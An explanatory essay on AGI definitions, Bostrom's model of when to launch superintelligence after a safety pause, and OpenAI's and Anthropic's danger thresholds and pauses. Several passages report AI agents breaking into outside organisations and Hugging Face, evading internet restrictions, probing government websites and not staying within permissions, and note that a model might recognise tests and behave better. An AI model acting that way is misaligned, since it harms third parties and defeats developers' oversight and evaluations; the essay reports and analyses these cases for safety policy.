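Judging which result shows Astra's real ability requires deciding what counts as part of the system. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass the test using it. But people keep their train of thought between moves when they play the games, so the harness with better memory may allow a fairer comparison with them. With the better-memory harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

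Models' scores are comparable only when they come from the same harness. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still an enormous improvement, and ARC Prize considers it a step change. Yet on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra initially scored no higher than the model it replaced.

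ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old could beat Astra at some trivial task. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge by. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring AGI would not be significant.

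Walsh, ARC Prize and Brockman could all accept the same scores and still disagree about the AGI label. Walsh has in mind everything a human mind can do, ARC Prize cares about learning, and Brockman was especially impressed by how well Astra uses a computer. Money may also affect who favours the label. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, and Walsh suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

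Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a declaration wouldn't matter has held up well in this case. OpenAI did restrict some of Astra's capabilities for most users, but it did so because the model could carry out cyberattacks, and it had announced the restriction before Brockman spoke.

### When AGI was in a contract

According to iClarified (2026), some of Microsoft's contractual rights under earlier agreements with OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which an independent panel would have decided. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged.

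Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote the agreement two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

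The old clause is a partial exception to the claim that nothing follows from a declaration of AGI, because two companies can agree to give a declaration consequences, just as they can agree to settle a bill on the first day of spring. The panel's decision would have set a boundary, but its members would have had to choose among competing definitions while both companies had money at stake. Fixed dates avoid that argument. Less than five months after the change, Brockman could say that AGI had probably arrived without raising the question of what Microsoft was owed.

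### Strict and vague boundaries

Some definitions of AGI remain coherent despite jaggedness. "At least as good as the best experts at every cognitive task" doesn't require weighting the tasks, because a system has to meet the standard on all of them. Two people who agreed on the list of tasks would have to give the same verdict. A single failure would also show that a system hadn't qualified, which is why Walsh was so confident.

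A rule that AI must succeed at every task to count as AGI is more useful for marking the end of a transition than its start. AI could transform most jobs and still never count as AGI because it kept failing at one obscure task. It would also be hard to prove that a system had passed, since testers can't try every task. Sarma and colleagues doubt that a laboratory can verify the broad abilities that matter most.

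Learning may be the best candidate for a real threshold in general ability. A system that could learn any new skill as quickly as an expert, and then keep it, could improve its weakest areas until they caught up with the rest, and the different definitions might then coincide again. Astra's results are evidence of fast learning within short games, but they don't show that a system can get steadily better at a job over a year. Without lasting memory, it would have to learn each new skill again.

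A vague boundary can also separate two very different states. Nobody can name the minute when day turns into night, but noon and midnight are still different. Similarly, a world in which AI does most work could differ enormously from today's even if nobody could say when it began. The lack of a sharp line therefore doesn't prove that AGI would be unimportant, and Narayanan and Kapoor need their separate argument about slow diffusion to support that conclusion.

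Because the threshold is vague and nobody knows how long the transition to advanced AI will last, a plan can't rely on waiting for a particular moment. Dusk is also gradual, but a town can switch on its lights at a set time because people know roughly how long dusk lasts.

### Which phased accounts survive

The critique is most damaging to accounts in which one level of intelligence brings several changes at once, as in Graylin's final phase. The reasoning that Kinder criticizes in Silicon Valley also fails, because people could disagree for years about whether machines can do essentially everything, while workers needed help the whole time.

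Good's intelligence explosion does not require a single intelligence threshold, only AI that does research well enough. Korinek and Suh's model does not require one either, because it uses full automation as a strict boundary, though economists would struggle to recognize that boundary outside the model.

Leicht's distinction between two phases also holds, because the phases are clearly different even though the boundary between them is vague. That vagueness would be a problem for his account only if a government waited for an announcement that the second phase had started.

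The accounts based on how people use AI hardly depend on whether there is a single threshold. Unemployment could trigger Anthropic's proposals, and companies could reorganize as Rothschild and his co-authors describe, while philosophers and chief executives still disagreed about whether AGI existed.

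## Bostrom's two phases and the pause for evaluation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long developers should hold back a finished AI system for safety work and testing. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before releasing it at scale.

The calculation counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. It gives no weight to people who might be born later, or to humanity's survival as a good in itself. Bostrom doesn't claim that nothing else matters, and he leaves the effect on future generations for later work. He also leaves AGI and superintelligence undefined, because he thinks the argument works wherever the line between them falls.

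### The break-even risk

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to dangerous surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may accept a high risk of dying in surgery, because the disease will kill them without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if:

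(1 − x) × 1400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

If success brought a life expectancy of only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The general form is:

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

Here m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 is the rate after a successful one, while q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is 1 divided by the rate, so 40 years corresponds to an m0 of 0.025. If life became twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

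The 97% depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one next year. Bostrom also tries a 3% discount rate, which makes each year count for about 3% less than the one before. The 40 years then count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33, so the break-even risk falls to 44%.

Average life expectancy can also hide a terrible outcome. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity and give the rest 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56, and almost everyone would call it an atrocity. A higher average therefore isn't enough to justify a launch. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

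### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, but they had a 50% chance of dying in a failed launch anyway, so the expected loss is only about 1.25 points. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, another year would lower it by just under 2 points, while about 2% of people would miss out on a long life, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

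Bostrom's formulas turn this comparison into a rule. If research cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, the risk after t years is p0·e^(−rt), where p0 is the starting risk and r = −ln(1 − g). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

From a starting risk of 50%, with g at 10%, that takes 9.4 years. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results for the basic model:

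| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Fast and slow safety progress can both favour an early launch. Very productive research soon removes most of the risk, so there is little reason to wait longer. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait with almost no gain in safety. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

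The delay also depends on what people value. In the next table, the starting risk is 50%, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Research cuts risk by 10% a year | By 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | At once |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | 6.7 years | At once |
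| Extra years matter less to those who have many | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The last row adds risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom represents this by valuing x years at x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), with γ at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. When γ is zero, each extra year adds the same value. With a higher γ, later years add less.

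Even this more cautious version favours launching with a 21% chance of killing everyone if safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. If research halved the risk each year, the figure would be 4%. The result therefore depends more on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured, than on the aversion to risk.

### The two phases and the safety windfall

In Bostrom's multiphase version of the model, people can't yet launch AGI at the start, and safety no longer improves at a constant rate. Phase 1 lasts until full AGI is technically ready for release. Phase 2 is a voluntary pause between that point and release at scale.

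Bostrom argues that safety should improve faster at the start of Phase 2 because researchers will have the system they are worried about. In Phase 1, they can study only its weaker predecessors and guess which methods will still work. In Phase 2, they can look for failures in the system itself, adjust it, and use its abilities to speed up their work. He calls this faster progress a "safety windfall". It slows as researchers run out of easy improvements, so he divides Phase 2 into four subphases, 2a to 2d.

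The table follows one of his eight scenarios from a starting risk of 50%. The last column applies his rates.

| Period | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 5 years | 5% | 39% |
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 27% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years and ends with subphase 2b. By then, another year of research would lower the risk by only about one percentage point, while about 2% of people would die before getting the benefits. Across the eight scenarios, the best pause ranges from 3.6 months to 4.1 years when the starting risk is 50%. If the starting risk is 1%, the best choice in all eight is to launch as soon as AGI is ready.

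The lengths of these pauses come largely from the lengths Bostrom chose for the subphases. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks, some pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of those it ends exactly when a subphase ends. If the windfall lasted three years, many of the recommended pauses would probably last three years too. The model gives a reason to keep pausing while progress is fast, but it can't predict how long that will be.

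Bostrom also considers shortening Phase 1, and sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is 20 years away by default and the starting risk is 50%. If people could choose, the best plan would be to skip the 20 years and launch after a pause of 1.3 years. By his rates, this would raise the risk at launch from about 10% to 26%. The plan is still better because, at his assumed death rate, about 39% of people would die of other causes in the extra time. The recommendation to hurry depends on counting those deaths and considering only the present population.

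### Tests that can change the launch date

Bostrom's final model adds uncertainty about the system, so the date depends on what researchers find. It runs as follows:

1. When AGI is ready, nobody knows how dangerous it is. The chance of catastrophe could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and each is equally likely.
2. Research lowers the true risk on the same schedule as before. Each time the risk falls by another 20% of its level at the last test, researchers run a new test.
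3. A system with a risk of r fails the test with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r.
4. Decision-makers update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the risk levels that made the result likelier.
5. They compare the value of launching now with the value of waiting for more research and more results, and choose the better option.

The table shows the calculation for the first test. By then, every possible risk has fallen by a fifth. Each row had a probability of 14.3% before the result.

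| Risk at the start | Risk at the first test | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 20% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79.2% | 5% | 28.3% |

The average risk is 40% before the test, 24% after a pass and 64% after a fail. The test is good at identifying terrible systems but doesn't separate fairly safe ones well. Systems with risks of 4% and 16% would both usually pass, although the second is four times as dangerous.

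Tests also become less frequent as research slows. If AGI were available today and subphase 2c cut the risk by 5% a year, the first three tests would come after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the fourth after about six years. The average wait would be 8.9 years for a system that began with a risk of 99%, and 1.4 years for one that began at 1%, because nobody would know at first that its risk was low.

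Testing can delay the launch and lower the average risk, or bring the launch forward and raise the risk. Compared with the best fixed date, it moves the average launch in this scenario from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If subphase 2c instead cuts the risk by 10% a year, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom counts both as improvements, the second because more people live to benefit from the earlier launch, but a regulator who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would reject the second.

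The model assumes that each test provides independent evidence. Real tests might all miss the same flaw, so a fifth pass would add little to the first. A system might also recognize a test and behave better than it would after release. Either problem would make a run of passes less reassuring than Bayes' rule suggests. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to change the release date based on the results.

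### Gradual release

In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that superintelligence may have no specific launch, because companies could develop and release it in many small steps. He expects the main considerations to carry over. The basic trade-off does, because delaying any step gives researchers more time to make it safe while people who would have benefited from it die.

Bostrom's estimate of the best pause length is less secure, because it assumes that a single launch brings both the danger and the medical benefits. If an early, fairly safe system could do most of the medical research, and the main danger came from a later one, fewer people would die while companies held the later system back. In Bostrom's tables, when AGI is available at the outset with a risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 when the pause begins. With a discount rate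 of 1.5%, it grows to 14.9 years. He doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world.

A pause is also less safe if people are already using a dangerous system. Gan (2026) shows why in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system, and it depends on how far ability advances. A pause prevents new step hazard, but state hazard continues to build up.

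The hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). In this invented example, a one-year pause halves the danger of every system, including the one already in use.

| | Early pause | Late pause |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hazard from the system in use | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Future hazard without a pause | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Future hazard after the pause | 0.6 | 0.2 |
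| Hazard during the pause | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | 70% | 33% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a pause | 46% | 47% |

Catastrophe becomes much less likely with the early pause but more likely with the late one. Research during the year of the late pause would have to cut the danger by nearly four-fifths, instead of half, for that pause to help. A large enough safety windfall might achieve that. Keeping the new system out of use would also help, although the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a system can do damage while its developers are still testing it.

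Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines a plan that puts most of the safety work first. The laboratory spends all its computing power on safety for a time, then develops AI along the path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it to follow that path, instead of half, which leaves more for safety. In Gan's scenario, a version of this plan has an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. These figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

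Gan's plan fails if lessons from today's systems don't apply to much stronger ones, which is also when Bostrom's windfall matters most. Someone deciding between an early pause and a late one would therefore want to know how often safety methods developed on one generation of AI have worked on the next.

Under gradual development, the windfall doesn't begin on a single day, because each new model gives researchers something new to study. The closest equivalent of Bostrom's pause would be a short evaluation before every major release. But if development stopped for 3.6 months before each of ten releases, the pauses would add up to three years, so the best length for one launch can't simply be repeated.

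### What people want besides a longer life

Nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Many people would also turn down the bargain for reasons the model leaves out. They may want their children to grow up, or their culture to continue, or to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom discusses love for other people. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her son might prefer an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out. That answers only part of the objection, because the wish for humanity to continue has no obvious opposing wish to offset it. He also defends working out what one moral view implies before combining it with others, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the implications of that one view as the full answer.

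Even people who cared only about their own lifespans would disagree about the date. The next table applies Bostrom's basic formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 80 | 15.3 years | 10% |

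Someone with ten years left would accept an almost 50% chance that everyone dies, including people with sixty years left. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. But that launch would also expose healthy children to a risk they have good reason to refuse.

The last row also shows the effect of medical progress without superintelligence. If ordinary research doubled the average person's remaining years from 40 to 80, the best delay would grow by about six years. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, and his main tables assume none, which favours an early launch.

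The model also assumes that everyone shares in the benefits. If only one person in ten gained the longer life and the rest kept their 40 years, the break-even risk in the simplest version would fall from 97% to 77%. The model also treats death as the worst outcome. Someone who thought superintelligence might leave most people permanently under the control of a few would need to subtract value for that possibility, which could lower the break-even risk much further.

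### Future generations

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considered a similar choice from the point of view of humanity as a whole. Waiting is still risky, because a war or an engineered disease might destroy civilization before superintelligence could protect it. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more.

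Suppose people wanted only to maximize humanity's chance of survival, and each year without superintelligence carried a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from launching superintelligence started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, they should wait about 38 years, when it would be just under 1%. If the yearly risk from other causes were 1%, the wait would be about 17 years and the risk at launch about 9%. Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19%.

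Even a modest concern for distant generations, less than people have for themselves, would be enough to change the result. In the same example, people who would give up a tenth of their maximum life expectancy could wait almost 20 years, which would lower the risk at launch to about 6%. Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for humanity if they reduced the risk of extinction.

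### Moratoriums and badly designed pauses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI because they think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence now. Part of their disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. In his model, with a discount rate of 3% and no improvement in the quality of life, the best delay is 93 years if the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year. If the risk is at least 50% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. Someone who shares Bostrom's concern for people now alive could still support something close to a ban.

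Bostrom's stronger objections to a pause are practical. A pause that came too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. A national pause with an exemption for the military could move the work into secret programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because the people in charge might always prefer to wait a little longer.

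These dangers depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company using its own lead to pause, because the pause ends naturally when a rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it, largely because the model assumes the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Bostrom thinks actual leads are a few months, so a company might have to end its pause before the end of his 1.3-year windfall.

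Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a stronger case for restraint. He argues that if developers need more time to make the next system safe and don't take it, they fail, however much AI helps with the research. He wants governments and companies to "build the brakes" so they can slow down if the evidence becomes alarming. This fits Bostrom's late pause but is harder to reconcile with rushing through Phase 1, because rivals would need time to negotiate an agreement and learn to check that everyone was keeping it.

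Carlsmith also questions the idea that rivals are bound to race. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival slows down, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so slowing down is probably better for both. Each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that didn't believe in the danger might rush anyway. Carlsmith also accepts that an agreement to slow down could concentrate power or give an advantage to authoritarian states.

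Bostrom sees some room for a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they neared dangerous systems, neither would have a lead it could use to pause alone. Both could still suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

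## Separate danger thresholds and the testing they trigger

Bostrom's pause happens once, when AGI is ready for release. AI companies already test every major model before release, and sometimes before their own staff can use it freely. They test for separate capabilities that could cause great harm, such as skill at cyberattacks, rather than for general intelligence. They set a danger threshold for each capability, and a model that reaches one gets stronger safeguards under the company's policy.

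OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers three areas and has two levels, High and Critical. The table shows where OpenAI placed two models it released seven months apart.

| Area | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Treated as High | Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Treated as High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High |

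Astra reached the top level for hacking while OpenAI still judged it to be below the High level for self-improvement, which requires a model to be as useful for AI research as a capable mid-career engineer. A single intelligence score would not show this difference.

### How a company tests for one danger

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on that model's abilities and safeguards, shows how the procedure works for cyberattacks:

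1. Name a harm. OpenAI worries about large, sustained attacks. A model is High if it removes an obstacle to such attacks, either by carrying them out from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting important security flaws automatically.
2. Choose proxy tasks. Testers can't let a model attack a real bank, so they test the skills an attacker would need. OpenAI studied past incidents and identified three: finding advanced flaws, carrying an attack through to the end, and working consistently. It chose a set of tests for each.
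3. Draw out the model's best performance. The model gets hacking tools and many attempts.
4. Compare the results with the line.
5. Decide on safeguards. An internal safety group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders make the decision.

Whether a model passes a test depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. On OpenAI's simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries, so a model that succeeds only 10% of the time would still have an 81% chance of passing. Allowing repeated tries is sensible when testing for danger, since a real attacker can also try again.

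Safety training can also hide what a model knows. In one biology test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold. But it had refused to answer many of them, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure lies between the two. OpenAI uses the higher one so that a model can't stay below the threshold by refusing to answer.

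### What "cannot rule out" does

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's warning level on all three sets of cyber tests. It completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for the previous version, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of flaws in web applications, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 90%, up from 87%. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not quite consistent enough for High. The test has 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so a gain of 3 percentage points is about three extra successes, which could easily be luck. The two models did equally well on the third set of tests.

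Passing didn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous. The simulated networks had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond, and OpenAI described strong results on all three sets as necessary but not sufficient for High. Irregular, an outside security company, also gave the model a set of long, multi-stage attacks, and it completed none of them. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence the model was High but couldn't rule it out, and so treated it as High. (Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling it the first model that "hits" High.)

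Under the "cannot rule out" rule, OpenAI applies heavier safeguards when the evidence is ambiguous, whereas requiring proof of danger would leave the model with lighter ones. That makes sense if missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than protecting against a harmless one. The heavier safeguards mainly burden people who do legitimate security work. After the February release, those who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access.

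The rule is informative only while some models still fail the warning tests. Before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. By September, it had retired two of the three sets of tests because the best models had nearly perfect scores. If every new model passes a test, the results can justify keeping safeguards in place but can't show whether the danger has grown.

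Companies also apply the rule differently. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, as it had promised to do for models of that strength, but did not treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

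### How Astra became Critical

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It stopped any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at this level during development as well as at release, because a model that can break into well-protected systems might do so while its developers are still testing it.

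OpenAI then tested Astra more directly. Its experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. These results are much stronger evidence than Astra's 100% score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, because OpenAI thought Astra might have remembered some of the flaws. In one case, it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that.

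OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model on 1 September. The outside evidence was less clear-cut. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular tested different targets, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show how much the results depend on what counts as "hardened".

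Astra's release began on 3 September, with its advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI's levels therefore set conditions on a model's release but don't prohibit it. Even at Critical, a model can go on sale once the company decides that its safeguards are good enough.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. It dropped that commitment in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should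 do.

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, but only in some circumstances. The term covers models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer has a significant lead |
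| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak or unknown safeguards | No commitment to delay |

The policy doesn't list the last situation, but it follows from the other two and is the most likely one in a close race. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

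*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem right. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, the old wording was falsely reassuring, but people who trusted it still have reason to give the new wording less weight.

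### Two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic already applies safeguards for this level, including programs that screen requests and answers, exceptions for trusted users, and protection against theft of the model.

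The second threshold concerns new weapons. In version 3.0, a model would cross it by significantly helping expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold in May. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the model must be able to stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons now need only be capable of damage at least as bad as COVID-19's.

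The new wording is easier to test, because evaluators can ask whether a team still needs the specialist. But a model that saved the specialist months of work without replacing them could stay below the new threshold, even though that might have counted as significant help under the old definition. A company that writes its own thresholds can move them as its models approach them, and outsiders then have to judge whether it has improved the test or made it easier to pass.

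Anthropic also promises less at this level than it thinks safety requires. It recommends that the industry protect such models against even well-resourced attackers, but commits only to extending its existing type of safeguards to more uses.

### Measuring a doubling of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

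"Double" here means two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company whose computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. To count as a doubling, the company would need a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, rather than 18-fold. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve that, because twice the effort doesn't always bring twice the progress.

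The new rate of progress has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This guards against mistaking one unusually good model for a new trend.

For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found that progress had not undergone a sustained twofold acceleration, which suggests that the company hadn't met this condition. A week of tests on one model can't settle the matter, because the condition depends on how quickly the whole company is improving its AI, partly with models already in use. The policy helps by letting Anthropic act on an acceleration it expects, but a forecast is much easier to dispute than a working attack on a browser.

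### Whether companies stop when results are bad

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused work in 2026, though the largest early pauses followed an accident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored some of that work fairly quickly under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

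Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its models had broken into outside organizations during badly configured tests.

OpenAI began a second pause in September. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that an agent in training had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026) connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had further safeguards.

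The clearest case of a company holding back a model is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says OpenAI dropped plans for an October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. Acting on a test result before release is close to what Bostrom has in mind, though the stakes are far lower than with superintelligence.

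These cases show that companies will make real sacrifices, but they are weaker evidence of what companies would do under more pressure. OpenAI could keep selling Astra while it held back the successor, and its training pause in August lasted two weeks. The company also decided for itself when its new security was good enough. A harder test would be whether a company with nothing else to sell and a rival about to launch would delay for a year if its results warranted it.

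### Evaluators from outside

Outside testers could make those decisions more credible, but they have usually had limited access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had little time with Astra before its release and couldn't complete its tests of the model working as an agent, according to OpenAI's system card.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of its models every three to six months. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive an almost complete copy of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic only has to arrange a review if a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve reviewers and to request a review.

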